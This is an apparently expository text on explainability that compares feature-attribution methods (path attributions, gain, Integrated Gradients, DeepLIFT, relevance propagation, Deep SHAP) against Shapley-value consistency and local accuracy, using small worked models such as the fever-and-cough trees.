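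Lundberg and Lee's inference about LIME is thus mostly right, although the theorem they based it on was missing a condition. When LIME's weights depend only on how many features are missing, interchangeable features get equal coefficients, so symmetry holds. The corrected theorem then applies, and any such weighting that doesn't return the Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. In practice, LIME fits a random sample of masks, which can break exact symmetry, but only through sampling error. For tabular data, LIME also changes the coalition values by sorting each feature's values into bins, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) identifies as LIME's other main difference from Lundberg and Lee's regression.

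Shortening the explanation can also violate consistency. Suppose an analyst uses equal weights and keeps only the two largest coefficients. The example model's attributions are then (2.75, 1.75, 0). Adding 10·x3 to the model raises feature 3's attribution to 10.75, making it the largest. Feature 2 is no longer in the top two, so its attribution falls from 1.75 to 0, even though its marginal contributions are unchanged.

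## Decision-path attribution in trees and equal splitting

Decision trees provide the best-known case of attributions that add up to the prediction but violate consistency. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests on single features, called splits, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas explained a tree's output by following the input's path. At each split, his method credits the tested feature with the change in mean output from the training examples that reach the split to those that continue down the same branch as the input. If a model adds or averages the outputs of many trees, the method does the same with their attributions.

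Path attributions satisfy local accuracy because their sum telescopes, as it does under a fixed order. The sum equals the leaf's output minus the baseline output, which is the mean output over all the training examples.

### Fever and cough

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed the violation with two small trees that score a patient's risk of a disease. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the mean output is 20 in model A and 25 in model B. Model A splits on fever first, and model B on cough.

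For a patient with both symptoms, the mean output in model A goes from 20 to 40 after the split on fever and then to 80 after the split on cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In model B, it goes from 25 to 50 after the split on cough and then to 90 after the split on fever, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

To check consistency, let v(S) be the mean output for patients who match this one on the symptoms in S, minus the overall mean. From model A to model B, cough's marginal contribution rises from 20 to 25 when it is added to the empty set, and from 40 to 45 when it is added to the set containing fever. Cough's path attribution nonetheless falls from 40 to 25. Fever's marginal contributions are 20 and 40 in both models, yet its path attribution doubles.

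| Method | Model A (fever, cough) | Model B (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | (20, 40) | (40, 25) |
| Fixed order: fever, cough | (20, 40) | (20, 45) |
| Fixed order: cough, fever | (40, 20) | (40, 25) |
| Shapley value | (30, 30) | (30, 35) |

The path method switches from the first fixed order to the second when the model changes. Keeping to either order throughout would be consistent. In both models, 20 units come from the interaction between the symptoms, and the symptom tested second gets all of them. Cough gains 5 units from the new term in model B but loses the 20 units of interaction, so its attribution falls by 15.

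The switch is a normal result of training, because training algorithms usually choose the split that reduces the prediction error most, and in model B that is the split on cough. Making a feature more important can therefore move it up the tree, where it gets less credit for interactions.

The order of splits can also differ without affecting the model's outputs. If a tree computes model A but splits on cough first, cough's attribution is 20 instead of 40. The coalition values are the same for both trees, so this too violates consistency.

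Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, an earlier version of the work, describe path methods as "similar to" using a single feature order set by the tree. The match is exact if no path tests the same feature more than once. If a path tests a feature repeatedly, that feature gets part of its credit at each test, with other features credited in between.

Lundberg and colleagues also object that the path method ranks fever above cough in model B, although cough has the larger effect. They blame this on inconsistency. But always introducing cough before fever gives the same attributions in model B, and that rule is consistent. The Shapley value ranks the symptoms correctly here because it also satisfies symmetry. In the 2018 paper, they repeat the mistaken claim that SHAP is the only consistent and locally accurate method.

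### How much the violation matters in practice

Lundberg and colleagues compared SHAP values with path attributions on real data by grouping people with similar attributions. If the attributions describe the model well, people in the same group should have similar predictions. Groups based on SHAP values explained more of the variation in predictions, both in census data and in Alzheimer's disease data, where the model predicted cognitive scores from gene activity.

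In another test, they trained a model to score the sentiment of airline tweets, using 1,686 word features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they replaced the feature with the most negative attribution with its value in a random training tweet. Replacing the features SHAP chose raised the scores most in total. Changing one feature while leaving the others in place is close to what leave-one-out measures, so this test is weaker evidence for the particular way SHAP divides an interaction.

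The difference can also be small. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) compared path attributions with SHAP values on two digit-recognition problems, using 1,000 randomized trees. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was close to 1.

A theoretical result in the same paper helps explain why randomization matters. If each split tests a feature chosen at random, path attributions become Shapley values in the limit of infinitely many trees and examples. The random choice makes every order of the features equally common, as in the definition of the Shapley value. For model B, averaging the path attributions from the two possible trees gives (30, 35). If the algorithm instead compares several features and picks the best split, some orders become more common than others, and the result no longer holds.

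Path attributions are faster to compute because they need only one pass down each tree. But Tree SHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, can explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds, so speed is a weak reason for most users to accept the inconsistency of path attributions.

### Gain and split count

Tree libraries also report global importances, which rate each feature over a whole dataset instead of for one prediction. Lundberg and colleagues found that two common ones are inconsistent, gain (the total reduction in prediction error from all the splits on a feature) and split count (the number of times the model splits on it). They found that permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows after randomly shuffling a feature's values, and the average size of a feature's SHAP values both moved in the right direction.

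With equally many patients in each leaf and labels that match the outputs, the two trees give these figures:

| Importance | Model A (fever, cough) | Model B (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | (400, 800) | (800, 625) |
| Split count | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Permutation | (1,600, 1,600) | (1,600, 2,050) |
| Average size of SHAP values | (20, 20) | (20, 25) |

The gains add up to the variance of the outputs, 1,200 in model A and 1,425 in model B, so gain has its own form of local accuracy. Gain violates consistency for the same reason as the path method. Splitting on cough reduces the squared error by 400 in model A if cough comes first and by 800 if it comes after fever. In model B, these reductions grow to 625 and 1,025. But cough also moves from the second split to the first, so its gain falls from 800 to 625.

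Sutera and colleagues show that gain also becomes a Shapley value under random splitting. Their theorem requires categorical features, splits that separate all of a feature's values, and entropy as the measure of error. A set of features then has a coalition value equal to the information it carries about the target. With best-split selection, the gains still add up and irrelevant features still get zero, but symmetry and consistency can fail. They add that choosing good splits may still be worthwhile because it can give more reliable estimates from finite datasets.

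In 2017, Lundberg and Lee reported that XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm all used gain by default. The documentation for version 4.1 of LightGBM, another popular library, gives split count as the default and gain as an option. According to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, XGBoost defaults to gain in its scikit-learn-style interface but to split count, called "weight", in the function get_score. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for the old release 0.80 lists the same default for get_score. The explanation library ELI5 uses gain for XGBoost models as a whole and an approach based on Saabas's post for single predictions. XGBoost and LightGBM also include Tree SHAP, which computes Shapley values, but their default importances are not Shapley values.

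XGBoost defines gain as the average over a feature's splits, not the total, which removes the violation in this example. Model A splits on cough twice, but one of those splits has almost no effect, so cough's average gain is 400, and it rises to 625 in model B. If the trees drop their useless splits, the averages are 800 in model A and 625 in model B, and the violation returns. Average gain can therefore depend on whether training removed a split that has almost no effect on the output.

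### Equal splitting

Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A's tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. An equal split was the most popular answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path method does. But an equal split also fits a much cruder rule, which ignores the individual features and gives each one the same share of the total:

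φi = v(all features)/M,

where M counts only the features present in the input, so that missingness holds.

Equal splitting gives (2, 2, 2) for the example model. It satisfies local accuracy and symmetry, so by Young's theorem it must violate consistency. For example, at input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, changing the model from 4·x2 to x1 raises feature 1's marginal contributions from 0 to 1. But the total to be split falls from 4 to 1, so feature 1's share falls from 2 to 0.5.

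In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, Basteck and Huettner (2023) identify one advantage of equal splitting over the Shapley value. They ask whether someone could inflate the importance of a group of features by altering the model. They allow any change that preserves the coalition value of every set containing either the whole group or none of it. Unless there are exactly two features, equal splitting is the only symmetric and locally accurate rule under which no such change can raise the group's total.

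The Shapley value is vulnerable to some of these changes. Adding the term 6·x1·(1 − x2)·(1 − x3) to the example model changes the output only when feature 1 is present alone. The prediction is still 6, but the Shapley values change from (3, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 0), so the total for features 1 and 2 rises from 5 to 6. Under equal splitting, their total stays at 4. Basteck and Huettner prove that the Shapley value resists changes that also preserve the marginal contributions of features outside the group. Here, feature 3's marginal contribution when added to feature 1 alone fell from 0 to −6.

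The protection comes at a high price, because equal splitting can't rank the features at all.

### A weaker form of consistency

In the example that broke equal splitting, feature 1's attribution fell only because there was less to divide. One might accept such a fall and apply consistency only when the total doesn't shrink. This gives a weaker condition, which Casajus and Huettner (2014), in *Weakly monotonic solutions for cooperative games*, call weak monotonicity:

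if v′(all features) ≥ v(all features), and v′(S with i) − v′(S) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S) for every set S without i, then φi(v′) ≥ φi(v).

Equal splitting satisfies it, since a larger total means a larger share for everyone. The Shapley value satisfies it because it satisfies full consistency. So does any fixed mixture of the two,

φi = α·(Shapley value of i) + (1 − α)·v(all features)/M,

with α between 0 and 1. Casajus and Huettner prove that there are no others among the symmetric and locally accurate rules. As Basteck and Huettner restate the theorem, for any number of features other than two, a rule satisfies symmetry, local accuracy and weak monotonicity if and only if it is such a mixture for some α from 0 to 1. The rule must cover all possible coalition values for the given features, and α must be the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't assume linearity.

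Casajus and Huettner describe the mixtures as a flat tax. The example model's Shapley values are (3, 2, 1). With α = 1/2, the tax takes half of each value and divides the 3 units collected equally among the three features, which gives (2.5, 2, 1.5).

The limits on α matter. With α = 2, the attributions are (4, 2, 0), which exaggerate the differences between the features. Adding 10·x2 to the model raises the total to 16 and leaves feature 1's marginal contributions unchanged, but feature 1's attribution falls to about 0.67. A negative α would lower a feature's attribution when its marginal contributions rose and the total stayed the same.

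With two features, other rules are possible. One such rule returns the Shapley values unless they differ by more than 2, in which case it narrows the gap to 2 without changing the total. It gives (1, 3) for the model 4·x2 and (1, 0) for x1, and no single α gives both results. The rule is symmetric, locally accurate and weakly monotonic. Requiring linearity excludes it. *Weakly differentially monotonic solutions for cooperative games* notes that an earlier theorem by van den Brink and colleagues, which assumes linearity, also covers the two-feature case.

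Path attribution violates even weak monotonicity. The total rises from 60 in model A to 65 in model B, so the condition applies, but cough's attribution still falls. Rescaled Banzhaf values also violate it, because adding 10·x2 to the example model raised the total but lowered feature 1's attribution.

The condition also excludes some rules that resemble the mixtures. *"Procedural" values for cooperative games* (Malawski, 2012) studies rules that add features in random order and divide each one's marginal contribution among the features present. If the whole contribution goes to the first feature added, the result is equal splitting. If it is split equally between the new feature and the one just before it, the result is the mixture with α = 1/2. But if it is split equally among all the features present, including the new one, the result is the solidarity value, which is not a mixture when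 there are three or more features. For the example model, the solidarity value is about (2.39, 1.97, 1.64). Adding 9·x2·(1 − x3) to the model changes neither the total nor any of feature 1's marginal contributions, yet feature 1's attribution falls to about 2.14.

The mixtures may not make good explanations. Basteck and Huettner argue that full consistency may demand too much independence, since it prevents a player's payoff from depending on how productive the others are. That concern is reasonable when people share income, but in an explanation, such dependence means giving credit to features that the model doesn't use. If the example model had a fourth, unused input, the mixture with α = 1/2 would give that input 0.75 of the 6 units. Requiring zero credit for null features rules out every mixture except the Shapley value itself.

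Equal splitting can also count as a Shapley value if the coalition values are changed. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025) prove in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* that every locally accurate, linear and symmetric rule is the Shapley value of a game in which each set's value is multiplied by a number that depends only on the set's size. For equal splitting, the multiplier is 1 for the full set and 0 for all others. When the model changes from 4·x2 to x1, the gain in altered value from adding feature 1 to feature 2 falls from 4 to 1, so consistency allows feature 1's attribution to fall. But these altered values misdescribe the first model, which outputs 4, not 0, when only feature 2 is present.

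## Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Three popular methods for neural networks, like path attribution in trees, use information about the model beyond its coalition values. Integrated Gradients uses the model's slopes at inputs between the baseline and the input being explained, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use the activity inside the network. All three can satisfy local accuracy but violate consistency as Lundberg and Lee defined it in 2017, though Integrated Gradients satisfies a version stated in terms of slopes.

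### Integrated Gradients

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi measures how fast the output rises as feature i increases and the other features stay fixed. Multiplying each feature's derivative at the input by the feature's change from the baseline gives (6, 5, 3) for the example model, the same as leave-one-out, and the total is again 14 instead of 6. The derivative can also miss a feature entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the derivative at x = 2 is 0, although the feature produced the whole output.

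Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

φi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

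In the example model, the line passes through the points (α, α, α), where the derivatives are 1 + 2α + 3α², 2α + 3α² and 3α². Their averages along the line are 3, 2 and 1, which are also the Shapley values. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on any sum of products in which no feature is raised to a power.

Local accuracy follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σ (xi − x′i)·∂f/∂xi. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each feature's term separately gives the attributions. The derivatives have to exist almost everywhere on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that this fails for max(x1, x2) at input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, where the whole line runs along the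 function's kink and the attributions are undefined.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so the total is only approximately right. With 50 steps, the summation formula in the 2017 paper gives attributions of 3.05, 2.05 and 1.03 for the example model, which add up to 6.13. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. This still takes far less computation than estimating Shapley values for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, where adding the pixels in just one order takes 10,000 model calls. But Integrated Gradients doesn't work for tree ensembles, because their outputs change in jumps.

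### A violation with unchanged coalition values

Replacing the term 2·x1·x2 in the example model with 2·x1·x2² leaves every coalition value the same, because squaring x2 changes nothing when x2 is 0 or 1. Along the line, however, the term's derivative with respect to x1 becomes 2α² instead of 2α, so its average falls from 1 to 2/3. The term's derivative with respect to x2 averages 4/3. The attributions become (8/3, 7/3, 1).

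The attributions still add up to 6. But feature 1's attribution has fallen from 3 to 8/3, even though none of its marginal contributions has changed, so Integrated Gradients violates the 2017 version of consistency.

With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients divides each product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. For example, if the output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and both features equal 2, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, while the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who use this example, find the unequal split fairer because x₁ enters the multiplication 100 times.

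Whether the exponent should matter depends on what the feature measures. If x2 records whether a patient has a fever, it is always 0 or 1, so x2 and x2² are equal for every possible patient. Feature 1 then loses credit because of how the model treats values of x2 between 0 and 1, which no patient has. If x2 is the brightness of a pixel, intermediate values are possible, and an explanation can reasonably depend on what the model does there. The 2017 version of consistency rules out any such dependence.

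Sundararajan and Najmi nonetheless connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change from the baseline into many small steps and treating each step as a separate feature. When the steps are taken in random order, the original features advance at about the same pace, so the inputs visited stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, the Shapley values of the steps, summed for each original feature, approach Integrated Gradients as the steps get smaller.

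### Consistency in terms of derivatives

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state a condition, which they call monotonicity, that compares derivatives instead of marginal contributions:

if ∂f′/∂xi ≥ ∂f/∂xi at every point between the baseline and the input, then φi(f′)/(xi − x′i) ≥ φi(f)/(xi − x′i).

Here f′ is a second model, and "between" refers to all points where each feature lies between its baseline and input values. The division accounts for features below their baseline, where a steeper slope means a larger fall in the output. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution.

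Integrated Gradients satisfies this condition because φi/(xi − x′i) is the average derivative along the line. If the new derivative is at least as large as the old one at every point, so is its average. In the example, the derivative with respect to x1 changes from 1 + 2·x2 + 3·x2·x3 to 1 + 2·x2² + 3·x2·x3. Since x2² is never greater than x2 between 0 and 1, the new derivative is never larger than the old one, and feature 1's attribution may fall. For feature 2, the new derivative is smaller when x2 is below 1/2 and larger when x2 is above 1/2, so the condition doesn't apply.

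When the coalition values come from a single baseline, the derivative version is weaker than the 2017 version, so any method that satisfies the 2017 version also satisfies the derivative version. A marginal contribution is the integral of the derivative as one feature moves from its baseline value to its input value. If one model's derivative is at least as large as another's everywhere, each of the feature's marginal contributions is also at least as large, or no larger if the feature's input value is below its baseline.

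Local accuracy and derivative consistency together therefore allow even more methods than the 2017 pair does. Integrating each feature's derivative along a path from the baseline to the input gives such a method, provided no feature moves backwards along the path. For example, the fixed order 1, 2, 3 corresponds to the path from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The Shapley value averages the results over all such paths along the edges of the cube, and Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal path.

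### Uniqueness claims and their repairs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, claimed that only path methods satisfy local accuracy, linearity, zero attribution for unused features, and independence from how the network is built. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim, like Lundberg and Lee's, needed another condition. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but a model's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative.

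Their counterexamples use paths that double back. One goes from (0,0) to (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), back to (0,0), and then straight to (1,1). For the model x1·x2², the attributions are (−2/3, 5/3). They add up to the output of 1, but feature 1 gets a negative attribution even though raising x1 never lowers the output.

The missing condition, non-decreasing positivity, forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for models with continuous derivatives, a method satisfies this condition, local accuracy and linearity, and gives unused features zero, if and only if it averages attributions over paths on which no feature moves backwards. They extend the result to many ReLU networks. Their theorem is the continuous counterpart of Weber's theorem on random-order values, and the missing condition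 resembles the one that Frye and colleagues left out when they cited Weber.

The 2017 paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only path method that treats symmetric features equally. Lerma and Lucas refuted this in 2021 with paths that are straight when two features have equal inputs and equal baselines, but not otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored uniqueness among methods that use a single path along which no feature's value reverses direction. They did so by adding scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

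Sundararajan and Najmi compared Integrated Gradients with baseline Shapley, their name for Shapley values computed with a single baseline. Both methods satisfy local accuracy, linearity, symmetry and scale invariance, and both give unused features zero attribution. They obtain baseline Shapley by adding demand monotonicity, which requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, increasing that feature's input value must not lower its attribution. They obtain Integrated Gradients by adding proportionality, which requires that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the input values.

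Two models at input (5,1) with a baseline of zeros show the difference.

| Model | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2)³ | (170, 46) | (180, 36) |
| min(x1, x2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

For (x1 + x2)³, the coalition values are v(1) = 125, v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 216, so feature 1's Shapley value is the average of 125 and 215. Integrated Gradients instead divides the 216 between the features in the ratio 5 to 1, as proportionality requires.

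For min(x1, x2), v(1) = v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1, so the baseline Shapley formula in the February 2020 text by Sundararajan and Najmi gives each feature 0.5. The text mistakenly reports 2.5 and −1.5, and interprets the negative value as feature 2 pulling the minimum down. No Shapley value here can be negative, because raising either feature never lowers the minimum. The 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients gives the correct equal split for a similar input.

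Integrated Gradients also violates demand monotonicity on the minimum. With x2 fixed at 1 and x1 at 0.9, feature 1 has the smaller value, so it gets the whole output, 0.9. If x1 rises to 5, the output rises to 1, but feature 1's attribution falls to 0, while its baseline Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. The fall in attribution doesn't violate either form of consistency, because both compare two models at the same input.

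Both uniqueness results rely on rewriting any attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this step with a one-feature method that returns f(x′) − f(x), the change in output with its sign reversed. It satisfies linearity and scale invariance, but it gives −1 when the output rises from 0 to 1, and a cost share can't be negative. The method also violates local accuracy. Sundararajan and Najmi leave that axiom out of the final statements of both results, although the cost-sharing theorem they quote for baseline Shapley includes it. Without local accuracy, doubling every attribution would still satisfy the axioms in either statement.

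Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a corrected version in which Integrated Gradients is the only method with local accuracy, linearity, scale invariance, proportionality and non-decreasing positivity. They also prove a result closer to Young's, using a stronger form of derivative consistency that can compare feature i in one model with a different feature j in another. For smooth models, only Integrated Gradients satisfies this condition, local accuracy and linearity, and also assigns zero to unused features.

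In (x1 + x2)³, for example, the two derivatives are equal everywhere, so the stronger condition requires equal attributions per unit of change. When x1 changes by 5 and x2 by 1, Integrated Gradients gives 180/5 = 36 per unit for x1 and 36/1 = 36 for x2, but baseline Shapley gives 34 and 46. Both theorems rely on a rule for comparing different features to establish uniqueness. Young's symmetry compares their marginal contributions and leads to the Shapley value, while comparing their derivatives leads to Integrated Gradients.

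### DeepLIFT's propagation rules

DeepLIFT runs a network twice, once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much each neuron's activity changes. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. DeepLIFT needs one rule for the sum and another for the nonlinear function.

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the linear rule for weighted sums, under which an input that changes by Δy contributes its weight times Δy. The bias cancels because it is the same for the input and the baseline. For the nonlinear stage, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the Rescale rule, which multiplies every contribution by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. To get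 a feature's attribution, one multiplies the weights and ratios along each route from the feature to the output, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's change from the baseline.

Local accuracy holds because each rule passes on the whole change at its stage. DeepLIFT's developers call this property summation-to-delta. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, requires the summed neurons to be a complete set of non-redundant inputs. Adding the contributions of two successive layers, for instance, would count the same change twice.

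A network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (5, 1), x1 − x2 and its ReLU both rise from 0 to 4, so the Rescale ratio is 1. The ReLU's contributions are 5 from feature 1 and −1 from feature 2. Subtracting these from the direct contribution of x1, (5, 0), gives (0, 1), the same as Integrated Gradients.

DeepLIFT's alternative rule for the nonlinear stage, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), it averages the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part. Here the positive part raises the ReLU by 5 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5. The negative part averages −0.5. The final attributions are 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and 0.5, which are the Shapley values. RevealCancel matches them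 here because it averages over both orders and each part contains just one feature. In larger networks, a part can combine many features, and the attributions may not match the Shapley values.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output f(x), which it calls relevance, and passes it backwards. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rj among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum:

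Ri = Σ [ai·wij / Σ ak·wkj] · Rj,

where ai is the activity of input i and wij is the weight from i to j. The outer sum runs over the neurons that i feeds, and the inner sum over all of j's inputs. If every neuron passes on all its relevance, every layer has the same total, a property called conservation.

Implementations often add a small stabilizer, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This ε absorbs some of the relevance, and biases can too, so *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes relevance as conserved except for the share they absorb.

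Conservation also differs from local accuracy. The model x1 + 5 outputs 6 at x1 = 1 and 5 at the baseline x1 = 0. If feature 1 receives all the relevance, its attribution of 6 conserves the output but exceeds the output's change of 1 from the baseline, so local accuracy fails. If the bias receives 5, feature 1 receives 1 and local accuracy holds. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by attributing the change in output.

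In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input up or down scales every neuron by the same factor, so the derivatives are constant along the line from a baseline of zeros. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and relevance propagation with a vanishing ε therefore all reduce to the derivative at the input multiplied by the input. Sarpong and Commey list the link between that product and relevance propagation among the known equivalences, and note that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients when the changes are small.

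### Two networks that compute one function

With biases, the attributions can depend on how a network is arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The late-bias network subtracts 1 after combining the features, while the early-bias network subtracts 1 from x1 before combining them. Their outputs are equal for every input because the intermediate results differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0. At input (3,1) with a baseline of zeros, both output 1.

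| Method | Late bias | Early bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, inputs take everything | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, biases take a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |

In the late-bias network, the features contribute 3 and −1 to the final ReLU's input. That input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the ReLU's output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In the early-bias network, the bias reduces feature 1's contribution from 3 to 2 before feature 2 enters, but feature 2's contribution is unchanged.

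DeepLIFT here lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires that networks with equal outputs for every input get equal attributions. They attribute the failure to the fact that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes. The ratios do cancel in the formula they print, however, because it has only one quantity at each stage. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs.

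These two networks have equal coalition values and equal derivatives, so a method that gives them different attributions violates both versions of consistency. Adding 0.1·x1 to the late-bias network makes feature 1's marginal contributions 0.3 larger and its derivative 0.1 larger than in the early-bias network, but DeepLIFT still gives the feature a smaller attribution, 1.8 compared with 2.

Lundberg and Lee were therefore right that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule violates consistency, although their theorem didn't prove it. The last row of the table shows that biases can also remove this difference, but the attributions then violate local accuracy. They should add up to 1 because the baseline output is 0.

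Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce either of the two networks, depending on its random starting point. A loan applicant who asks which facts led to a refusal should not get a different answer for that reason. One could still defend implementation dependence for an engineer who may want to know how one of the networks works, because the two do work differently.

### Deep SHAP

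Using Shapley values inside the network doesn't solve the problem. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP computes them for small parts of a network and combines them backwards through the network, as DeepLIFT does. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this approach to x1·x2·x3 with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the last multiplication gives half the credit to x3 and half to x1·x2, which the earlier multiplication splits equally between x1 and x2. The result is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the network computes x1·(x2·x3), the result is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The Shapley value for the whole function is 1/3 for each feature.

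The attributions add up to 1 either way, but they violate consistency and symmetry. For the example model, multiplying x1 by x2 first gives (2.75, 1.75, 1.5), the same as the Owen value with features 1 and 2 in one group. Multiplying x2 by x3 first in the three-way term gives (3.5, 1.75, 0.75). The analyst chooses the Owen value's groups in advance, whereas Deep SHAP takes them from the network's structure.

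### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, make both properties harder to preserve because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Their attention mechanism updates each word's representation with a weighted average of numbers called values. The network computes the weights by multiplying two other sets of numbers, queries and keys, and applying softmax, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1.

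Two versions of relevance propagation handle these products differently. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between its factors, so its attributions, like Deep SHAP's, depend on how the product is bracketed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for x1·x2·x3 at input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The attributions are (6, 6, 12) if x1·x2 is computed first and (12, 6, 6) if x2·x3 is computed first.

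They also tested the effect on images of handwritten digits. They built two attention networks without softmax, with the same weights, that differed only in the order of the matrix multiplications, which doesn't affect the output. The correlation between the two networks' attributions was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for Integrated Gradients. Standard transformers apply softmax between the multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

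You and colleagues judge accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out. In that experiment, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to 0, and that of Integrated Gradients was −0.37. On movie-review sentences, using the language model BERT, CP-LRP reached 0.52 and AttnLRP 0.22. On longer reviews, CP-LRP reached 0.26 and AttnLRP 0.25. These results favour CP-LRP for estimating the effect of removing one word with little compute. They don't make it a better way of dividing the output, since leave-one-out itself violates local accuracy.

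Normalization layers, which rescale a neuron's inputs by their overall size, can break conservation. For example, x1/(x1 + x2) equals 0.75 at input (3,1), but multiplying each derivative by its feature gives 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to 0. This happens because scaling both features equally leaves the output unchanged. *HiLRP* (2026) includes a safeguard against normalization silently removing relevance in this way.

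A common remedy is to hold the attention weights and normalization statistics fixed, as *Playing the network backward* describes for several methods. With the denominator fixed at 4, the toy model's attributions are 0.75 and 0, which add up correctly but omit feature 2's effect of lowering the output by increasing the denominator. The attributions also depend on the implementation. If the network computes the same function as 1 − x2/(x1 + x2), the same remedy gives attributions of 0 and −0.25 and leaves the constant 1 unassigned.

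Relevance can also go to parts of the network that an explanation doesn't report. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) measured how much went to positional embeddings, the numbers that encode where each patch of an image lies. The shares were 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% in the Tiny, Small and Base versions of the image model DeiT. An explanation that lists only the relevance of the patches' contents omits that share of the total. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers also skipped the layers between attention blocks when redistributing relevance.

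Integrated Gradients, too, can lose implementation invariance when applied piece by piece. *LIG* (2026) uses it within single transformer layers, so that the contributions add up at each boundary. Chaining these contributions back to the input would make the attributions depend on where the boundaries lie. For (x1·x2)·x3 with all features equal to 1, Integrated Gradients splits each multiplication equally, so the chained attributions are again (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

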